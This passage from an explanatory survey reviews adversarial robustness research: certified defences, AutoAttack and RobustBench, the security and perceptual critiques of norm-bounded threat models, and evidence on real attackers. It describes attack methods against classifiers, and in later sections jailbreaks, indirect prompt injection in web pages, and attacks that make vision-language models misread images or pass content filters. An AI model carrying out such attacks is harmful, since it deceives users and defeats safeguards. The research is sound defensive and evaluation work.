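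The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "panda". No other class can have more than the remaining 10%, so R is at least 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

A perturbation δ of length 0.3 shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by 0.3, which is 0.6 standard deviations. We know only that f classifies 90% of the original cloud as "panda". In the worst case, the other 10% lies entirely on the side towards which δ points, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the old centre and therefore 0.68 from the new one. f still classifies about 75% of the shifted cloud as "panda", so g's output does not change. The share falls to one half only when δ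 reaches 1.28 standard deviations, which gives the radius of 0.64.

The proof holds regardless of how f works, and Cohen and colleagues showed that these probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius. But a computer can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Each certificate also applies only to g, not to f on its own.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise. The results on ImageNet show the cost:

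| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, and at the time no other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. The radii are small for images of this size. A perturbation of length 0.64, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, changes each value by less than half a brightness step.

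Interval bound propagation instead calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take over the whole ball, and certifies the image if the correct class must score highest. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network from this line of work with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, far fewer than networks without a proof.

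*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out that a single counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy of 70% allows for failures. But certificates are reliable only if the software that issues them is, and Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification tools. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays constant, and that answer may be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found cases where people disagreed with a certified model.

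### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most defences come with no proof, so their scores depend on how hard someone tried to break them. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because researchers were often not trying hard enough. They describe it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

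- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with large steps and halves the step size whenever progress stalls, then continues from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which ignores gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries to the network as it tries out random changes.

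The second loss fixes a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a network's scores for its top three classes are 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct. If we ignore the remaining classes, its probability is about 0.88. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to step in. The replacement loss uses the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This ratio is (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4 before and after the multiplication. Croce and Hein found a published defence with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough for PGD to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

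Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten points. Even papers that tried to follow published evaluation guidelines had overestimated their defences. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not regard it as the strongest possible attack.

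RobustBench turned the test into a public ranking. Croce and colleagues restrict it to models that have useful gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder to run. They also invite stronger attacks on individual models, and the site shows the lowest known score beside the AutoAttack one. Four published defences near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list classify between 89% and 94% of unaltered images correctly, but less than 2% under attack.

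Because the perturbation ball and the label were fixed, one team could retest dozens of other people's defences and show which ones worked. This is the best evidence for the value of a simple problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test.

AutoAttack has known limits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many properties of image classifiers, used weaker attacks because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without robustness training below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. He also describes defences that use an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it. Their apparent robustness disappeared once evaluators computed the gradients correctly and accounted properly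 for the randomness.

Robust accuracy is also an average, so it can hide groups of images on which a network is much less robust. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones already close to a decision boundary. Attacks at 8/255 then succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images, but restored the original label on 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned. This is a severe test because the network had learned false labels for those images, but the average score did not show the difference.

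### The scores since 2017

Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack gives 44.04% for their method. The table follows the record from there, using AutoAttack or a stronger attack where one exists:

| Year | Main addition | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
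| 2020 | Larger network, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images, modified network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The first five rows come from RobustBench, where the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first in April 2026. The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. Their network's score appears to be the highest published score that nobody has since reduced, although RobustBench had not listed the network by April 2026.

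Bunzel's comparison includes a higher score, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, which takes the 73.71% network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal values. That operation also obstructs gradients. An attack that works around the obstruction lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the addition.

Progress has slowed, and much of it has come from scale. The 2024 and 2025 networks both use TRADES, a training method from 2019. Wu and colleagues reached 71.31% with a smaller transformer trained for 2,000 passes, and gained the rest with a larger model and 10,000 passes.

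Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Extrapolating from smaller runs, they predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human accuracy on attacked images. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. They conclude that scale alone will not solve the problem.

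### Benefits without an attacker

Part of the case for adversarial training rests on its uses outside security. Croce and colleagues list some of these uses to explain why norm-bounded robustness is still interesting. One is transfer learning, where developers take a network trained on one task and adapt it to another. Several groups have found that robust networks often adapt better, even though they are less accurate on the original task.

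Another benefit of robustness is interpretability. An ordinary network's gradient with respect to the pixels usually looks like noise when plotted as an image, while a robust network's tends to follow edges and shapes that people recognise. The benefits also include more stable training of image generators.

These benefits support using the training method more than they support the definition, because a network could learn features that transfer well even if some perturbations in the ball changed an image's correct label.

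### An unsolved toy problem

Rando and colleagues call robustness within a norm ball a "toy" problem and stress that it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They are more worried about the new problems posed by large language models, which much of the field has moved on to studying. They argue that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block. A computer can check an attack on a classifier by comparing two labels, but someone has to decide whether a jailbreak's output is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Researchers now often leave this decision to another language model, which may count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can also get a nearly perfect score while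 missing whatever the judge misses.

Jailbreaks have no natural equivalent of the norm ball either. Researchers who attack image classifiers limit the size of the change because a large one, such as replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, can also change the right answer. Researchers who study jailbreaks allow any prompt, because instructions for building a bomb are unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Text is also discrete, which makes gradients a poor guide, and in 2025 people still found better attacks than automated searches did. Companies update their models without notice, so other researchers often cannot repeat an experiment.

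Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real security. They accept that showing an attack on a vaguely defined target is worthwhile when the harm is clear, but for scientific understanding they want researchers to pick out formal sub-problems, as the norm ball once did for images. If the field cannot make progress on those, they see little hope for the broader ones. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly reason that failure on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 is a bad sign for much larger models.

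This is a looser argument than the one about necessary conditions. An attacker cannot send small pixel changes to a text model, so failure to defend against them does not entail failure to defend a text model. Some researchers whom Rando and colleagues discuss have suggested that defending a text model may also be easier, since a safeguard only has to block certain outputs, while a classifier has to find the right answer for every image. The toy image problem may also be unsolved partly because of how it is posed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the attacked images in their test no longer fit the labels they are scored against.

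## The security critique: attackers are not limited to small changes

Robustness inside a norm ball may be necessary for security, but it does little for a defender if attackers have easier options outside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues made this objection in 2018. They found well over fifty defence papers that used the same rules: the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped establish these rules in 2014. Many of the papers promised better security, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of none that used the rules to protect a real system and worked out who might attack it and how. They did not object to studying small perturbations for other reasons.

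### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender. The rules of the game form a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and also who moves first. If attackers must commit to a method before the defender trains a model, the defender can collect examples of that method and train on them. Defence papers usually assume the order that is harder for the defender, in which the attacker can study the finished model.

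The rule that matters most here is what the attacker may submit, which Gilmer and colleagues call the action space. They distinguish five:

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so slightly that people cannot tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
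| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding advertisement makes a voice assistant buy something |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | A spam message still advertises its product |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to open a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

People who pirate boxing broadcasts don't need to make subtle changes to the video. They crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. Their viewers want them to succeed and tolerate these changes as long as they can follow the fight. When spammers compose an image from scratch, there is no original against which to measure a perturbation.

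The bounded definition best matches the case where an attacker's changes must be indistinguishable from the original input, but the match is loose because norms are a poor proxy for what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system whose attackers face that requirement and could not find one. Subtle changes often help an attacker by providing deniability or more time before anyone reacts. But an attacker who cannot make a subtle change can make a larger one or start from a different input, and a defence that stops only subtle changes prevents neither.

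### Stop signs and malware

Defence papers often motivated their work with a scenario in which an attacker slightly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. These attacks need no knowledge of machine learning, and they work in any light and from any angle. A subtle perturbation has to keep working as lighting, distance and perspective change, and it may not fool the particular model in the car.

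Self-driving cars must also handle signs that have blown over, junctions with missing signs, and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs on them. Their designers therefore need safeguards against missed signs whether or not anyone attacks. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a car would be safer with a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

Attacks on road signs have since become more effective. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests on production cars, mostly with false speed limits, in which the cars displayed the attacker's chosen sign in 97% of runs. Such attacks work outside the laboratory, but the tests measured what the cars displayed, not how they drove. The tests also do not show that an attacker would find this easier than putting a bag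 over the sign.

Malware was another common example. Some defence papers imagined an attacker who takes a malicious program and changes a few of the features that a detector examines. Real malware authors write the program themselves and only need it to work. They already produce viruses that encrypt their contents and vary the decryption code so that copies look different. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that such attackers would limit themselves to small edits of a randomly chosen file.

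A more recent case shows that small changes can still be useful to attackers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Gmail's malware scanning, where a neural network identifies an attachment's file type and sends it to a specialised scanner. By changing 13 bytes of a file, they could mislead this network in 90% of cases. With the defence Google has since deployed, even a well-resourced attacker must change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues argue that, for this system, creating an adversarial example is easier than disguising what the malware does.

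The attack used gradients, but the attacker did not have to keep the change small. As Nasr and colleagues explain, people do not judge whether a file is malicious. A program that still does harm after 1,000 bytes have changed is still malware. The researchers count bytes to gauge how vulnerable the network is and to compare defences, not because the number matters to an attacker. Whether attackers use gradients is a separate question from whether they need small changes, but the debate often treats the two as one.

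Other stock examples have simpler problems. A driver could perturb a licence plate to confuse a traffic camera, but covering the plate with mud would also prevent a person from reading it in the photograph. Someone could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but the bank will reverse the payment once a teller compares that amount with the cheque.

### The test set attack

The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit an unaltered image and hope that the classifier gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on unaltered test images, so all of them were open to this attack.

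This is a problem for adversarial training, which usually raises the error rate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained network mislabelled 4.8% of unaltered images, and their PGD-trained network 12.7%. An attacker who submits random test images would need about 21 attempts on average to find an error in the undefended network and about eight in the defended one. The gap has since narrowed. The 2025 network with a robust accuracy of 74.97% mislabels only 4.24% of unaltered images, slightly fewer than the undefended network of 2017.

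Even if robustness within the ball is a necessary condition, training for it can leave a system worse off when the attackers it actually faces submit ordinary images, as in the test set attack.

People have carried out this attack for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judged whether a picture showed a hot dog, posted pictures on Twitter that had fooled it, including pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Presumably few of these users knew anything about the model.

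The attack works only if the attacker does not mind which image the classifier gets wrong. A pirate who wants to stream a particular boxing match cannot substitute another video that the filter misses. Ordinary error is therefore a better guide to security in the unconstrained case than in the content-preserving one.

Gilmer and colleagues also cite a theorem from Gilmer's earlier work relating the two kinds of error. For one high-dimensional synthetic dataset, even a tiny ordinary error rate means that a typical input lies close to an error. An attacker could reliably find errors in a model that misclassified fewer than one input in 100 million. On that dataset, a model can become much more robust in ℓ2 only by making far fewer ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues do not claim that the relationship is as tight for photographs. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that it is not, since adversarial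 training there raises both robust accuracy and ordinary error.

### Two attacks on an MNIST defence

Gilmer and colleagues tested their argument on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Many researchers had attacked this network within its ℓ∞ limit on perturbations, and none had broken it. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that the original digit stay clearly readable, to model an attacker who wants to get a prohibited picture past a filter while keeping its subject recognisable.

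Their first attack changed only the background. They counted every pixel brighter than 0.7, and every pixel within two steps of one, as part of the digit, and let the attack set the rest to any value. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although its robust accuracy inside its ball was 89%. A network can therefore score well inside its ball and still fail completely against an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible.

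A larger ball would not solve the problem, because the background changes are so big in every norm that any ball containing them would also contain digits of other classes.

The other attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no gradients and no knowledge of the network's weights, design or training data. The network made its first mistake after a median of six queries.

Gilmer and colleagues did not find the background result surprising, because Mądry and colleagues had designed the network to resist only small ℓ∞ changes. MNIST also makes the attack unusually easy to automate, because a simple brightness rule can separate a white digit from a black background. An attacker with a photograph might have to mark the background by hand.

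### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a classifier which makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed in a separate subsection of the paper, where he wrote that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. He argued that how often errors occur matters for ordinary use, while for security it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models.

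His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces a single altered version of each image. A single point has no volume, so a random search of the ball would essentially never find it. The formula gives that point directly, and most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify it. The undefended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was wrong on 96.5% of images attacked with PGD, so an attacker who can compute gradients will usually succeed with the first image, while the test set attack takes about 21 images.

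Goodfellow concluded that developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker by the conditions they expect in use. It is usually too optimistic to assume no attacker is present and too pessimistic to assume one always is. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation showing that a defence called adversarial logit pairing is worthwhile only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

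We can do the same for the networks of Mądry and colleagues. Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker who uses PGD within the ball. Ordinary training gives an average accuracy of

95.2(1 − p) + 3.5p

and PGD training gives

87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p

The two are equal when p is about 0.16, so the defended network does better if more than roughly one input in six is an attack of this kind. If the attackers submit ordinary images instead, the defended network does worse, whatever share of the inputs comes from them. Goodfellow's argument about findable errors is sound, but how much it favours adversarial training depends on how real attackers work.

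### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) began by searching for evidence in the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS, and explains why many pose little risk. In some, success would not have served a real attacker's goals. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

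Apruzzese and colleagues then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses image classifiers to examine elements such as logos and login forms. In July 2022, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others looked unlike anything in the training data.

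The tricks on the 100 pages took little effort and were visible. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left the name out on 16. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

This is good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. A finished page does not show how its author made it, and in slides for a later talk, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) answered their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would exclude any attack that fooled the detector completely.

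*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) uses the same 100 pages as evidence that attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, but notes that these attackers rely on their knowledge of phishing and may use different methods from those in computer vision research. The two papers largely agree about what the attackers did but differ over how much of it to call adversarial machine learning. This difference is similar to the one between the broad and narrow senses of "adversarial example".

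Real systems also hinder more technical attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first three check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour, and the fourth is a classifier that judges the content itself. A blocked attacker usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. This hampers both the test set attack and attempts to study the classifier through repeated queries, so it does not favour either side of the dispute over ordinary error.

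Skilled attackers can need fewer queries. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The winners succeeded on every page with only 320 queries because they knew web code in detail. They had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, but it would have taken too many queries.

Later work mostly supports Apruzzese and colleagues. After a Microsoft team attacked more than 100 of the company's AI products to find their weaknesses, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks without access to a model's internals work less well on commercial cloud services than earlier papers had suggested. For software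 that detects network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients.

Attackers do target language models, but they do it with text. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in a web page for an AI system to read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this on live websites, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes real cases that researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint found in 2026. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported the first attempt it had observed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. As with jailbreaks, no norm ball describes what these attackers may write.

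### Attacks that must go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues allowed that limiting attackers to small changes might still turn out to have a realistic use. One candidate is vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that developed TRADES) studies these models. People ask them whether a news photograph is genuine or which of two products to buy. These users can see the picture and assume the model sees the same thing.

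An attacker can exploit that assumption by altering the picture so that the model misidentifies what it shows. The model then answers accurately about the wrong content, and the user trusts the false answer. Zhang and colleagues call this authority laundering. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent it, because the request contains nothing harmful for the model to refuse.

Their threat model consists of an adversary, a model and an observer. The adversary controls the image, and sometimes the question, but cannot see inside the model. The observer, usually the person who relies on the model's answer, sees both the image and the answer. The attack succeeds only if the answer serves the adversary and the observer accepts the exchange as genuine. A bag over a stop sign is enough to make a self-driving car miss the sign, but an equally obvious change to a news photograph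 would alert the person the attacker wants to deceive.

Zhang and colleagues tested six widely used models. They made hundreds of attempts to get models to misidentify people or accept images that their content filters should block, with success rates from 22% to 100%. The lowest rate was for making a model name a particular wrong person. That model failed to name the right person in 84% of cases, so preventing a correct identification was much easier than causing a specific wrong one. In another test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, and the models called them fake in 37.5% to 100% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues used only long-established methods and expect a determined attacker to do better.

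The attacks had limits. The identity attacks were useless against two models that declined to identify people at all. Images with prominent text were harder to disguise. A long reply could also expose the deception by describing something that was not in the picture. Zhang and colleagues chose their images by hand and do not report any such attack by a real adversary, so their results show that these attacks are feasible but not how common they will become.

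Even so, this is a serious answer to the claim that no real system gives attackers a reason to keep their changes small. Most of the perturbations stayed within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the usual benchmark radius for CIFAR-10, so failures inside the ball can matter outside benchmarks. The scenario also largely removes the worry that a perturbation might change the human label, because an attack meant to deceive a viewer works only if people still see the original content.

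The match with the bounded definition is still loose. Users seldom have the original picture to compare, and the attacker chooses which picture to alter. It therefore matters more that the altered picture looks genuine (Gilmer and colleagues' non-suspicious case) than that it is indistinguishable from a given original. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attentive viewer can sometimes see their perturbations, and that an attack can succeed even if it fools only some viewers.

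In their attacks on content filters, the people who view the image are supposed to recognise the prohibited content and only the model has to miss it, so these attacks do not depend on concealment in the same way. As with the boxing pirate, a visible change would work just as well if it fooled the model and kept the content. These attacks have the highest success rates, so those rates support the content-preserving threat model more than the bounded one.

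Zhang and colleagues expect the underlying weakness to persist and look for protection in the surrounding system rather than in higher robust accuracy. Even with higher robust accuracy, an attacker can test many altered images in private and publish one that works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one success about 64% of the time. They suggest that a model could describe the image so that users notice when the description doesn't fit. Cameras could attach cryptographic proof of where an image came from, and platforms could stop presenting a model's answers as authoritative. Gilmer and colleagues had also urged designers to consider defences outside the classifier, such as a voice assistant that notifies its owner whenever it receives a command.

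## The perceptual critique: norms do not measure what people see

An attack on a news photograph works only if viewers notice nothing wrong, so studying such attacks requires a measure of what people notice. The perceptual critique accepts that attackers should be limited to changes people can't perceive, but rejects the norm ball as a way to measure this. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, because some similar-looking images are far apart in the norm and some images that are close in the norm look different.

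### Large distances between pictures that look alike

Suppose a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is black on the left half and white on the right. Shifting it one pixel to the right changes only one column, which turns from white to black. Each of the column's 96 values (32 pixels in three colour channels) changes by 1.0, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1.0, about 32 times the standard radius of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, nearly 20 times the standard radius of 0.5. Yet the two pictures look the same. Enlarging the ball to cover the shift would not help, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.0 contains every possible image.

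Small rotations and shifts can also produce large ℓp distances in photographs. Sharif and colleagues measured the distances for two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that another team had slightly rotated and shifted until a network misclassified them. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, and the largest single change was at least 0.87. Networks trained against norm-bounded attacks can also misclassify such pictures.

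### Equal distances between pictures that look different

Engineers who compress and transmit images knew about this problem before adversarial examples became a research topic. They usually measure distortion by the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to the pixels. For images of a given size, it ranks distortions exactly as the ℓ2 norm does. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) distorted a portrait of Einstein in six ways, by raising the contrast, raising the brightness, adding two kinds of noise, compressing it heavily and blurring it. All six versions had errors between 306 and 313, or a typical change of about 17.6 brightness steps per pixel. Although they were almost equally far from the original in ℓ2, the brighter copy still looked fine and the compressed one was plainly damaged. Shifting the portrait slightly to the side gave an error of more than 870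 with almost no visible loss of quality.

Wang and Bovik trace the failure to four assumptions built into every ℓp norm:

- The arrangement of the pixels does not matter. If we scramble two pictures in the same way, the distance between them stays the same, although noise that was hard to see may become obvious.
- The picture underneath does not matter. An error pattern that follows the contours of one photograph can be hard to see there and glaring on another.
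- The sign of a change does not matter. Adding 20 brightness steps to every pixel makes a picture brighter, while randomly adding or subtracting 20 makes it grainy.
- Every pixel counts equally. The same noise is conspicuous on a smooth face and almost invisible on a patterned background.

Two perturbations of the same length can also differ in whether they change what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. When they added random noise of the same length to the original, the photograph looked unchanged. They expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

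Which norm best matches perception depends on the example. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.25 leaves it easy to read but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 7, so the 9 is closer to the original 7 than the noisy copy is. The ℓ∞ norm ranks the noisy copy as closer, since its pixels change by only 0.25, while the 9 differs from the 7 by 0.996 at some pixel. But Goodfellow noted that ℓ0 can do better in other examples. The shifted black-white edge is such an example, since only 32 of its 1,024 pixels change.

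### What people saw at small distances

Sharif and colleagues tested sufficiency with 399 participants in three online studies, one for each norm. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes. A participant's images were all unaltered, all adversarial examples made to fool a network, or all altered to mislead both the network and people. The two kinds of altered image were about equally far from the originals.

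For the ℓ0 study, one of the researchers edited 75 digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. For the other two, a program searched for perturbations that fooled the network while making the picture look less like the original. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the original label.

| Distance | Dataset | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
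|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4% to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Participants' confidence averaged 4.19 on a five-point scale for the edited digits, so most of them evidently saw a different digit. Their confidence fell to about 3 for the photographs altered to mislead people. Many of those photographs had probably become hard to recognise, rather than coming to look like something else, such as a dog instead of a cat.

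The study shows that a norm bound alone cannot guarantee similarity. It does not settle whether the usual CIFAR-10 bounds are safe, because it used an ℓ2 distance twelve times the standard radius and an ℓ∞ distance about three times the standard. Sharif and colleagues chose the ℓ2 distance themselves because they found no published limit, and they acknowledged that it might be impossible to fool people at smaller ones. They also warned against concluding that earlier adversarial examples were visible, since a norm ball can contain misleading images that a particular attack never produces.

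### Distance inside a network

Replacing norms with a measure closer to human perception does not necessarily solve the problem. The structural similarity index (SSIM) was designed to match people's judgements of image quality and gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that it, too, can rate different images as similar and similar images as different. It gave 0.89 to photographs of two different animals, but only 0.77 to one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it. An image of a horse and a slightly rotated copy scored 0.36.

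Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead compare what two images do inside a neural network. They use an existing distance called LPIPS:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a list of the network's internal values, or activations, when it processes x. Each layer computes several values, called channels, at every position in the image. LPIPS scales the vector of channel values at each position to length 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results from all layers into one list.

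Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels. At one position, the channels are 3 and 4 for the first image, and 4 and 3 for the second. After rescaling they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 0.28 apart. Dividing by √4 gives 0.14, which is the layer's contribution if the other positions match. If the second image's channels were 6 and 8 instead, rescaling would give (0.6, 0.8) again and the distance would be zero. LPIPS therefore responds to changes in the pattern of activations but ignores their overall strength.

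Perceptual adversarial training puts this distance into the min-max objective:

min over θ of E[ max over x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε of L(θ, x̃, y) ]

The label y is still fixed, so the method still relies on the label-preservation assumption. The inner attack is harder than PGD because no simple formula projects an image back into this ball. Laidlaw and colleagues replace the strict limit with a penalty. Their attack maximises

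loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

and adjusts λ until the altered image stays within the limit. Training uses a faster version of this attack. The distance can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the classifier that is being trained, in which case the ball changes as the classifier learns.

In a test of LPIPS against human vision, online participants saw pairs of images, each for one second with a quarter-second blank between them, and judged whether the two were the same. They made about 14,000 judgements on pairs from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The share of pairs they called different rose with the average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation is between averages for whole groups of attacked images, so it is much weaker evidence that the distance is right for any single image.

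Laidlaw and colleagues then tested CIFAR-10 networks against four attacks that perceptual training had not used: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, small local distortions of shape, and recolouring. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "All four" is the share of images that a network classified correctly under every attack in this set, and the last column gives accuracy under their own perceptual attack.

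| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Distortion | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

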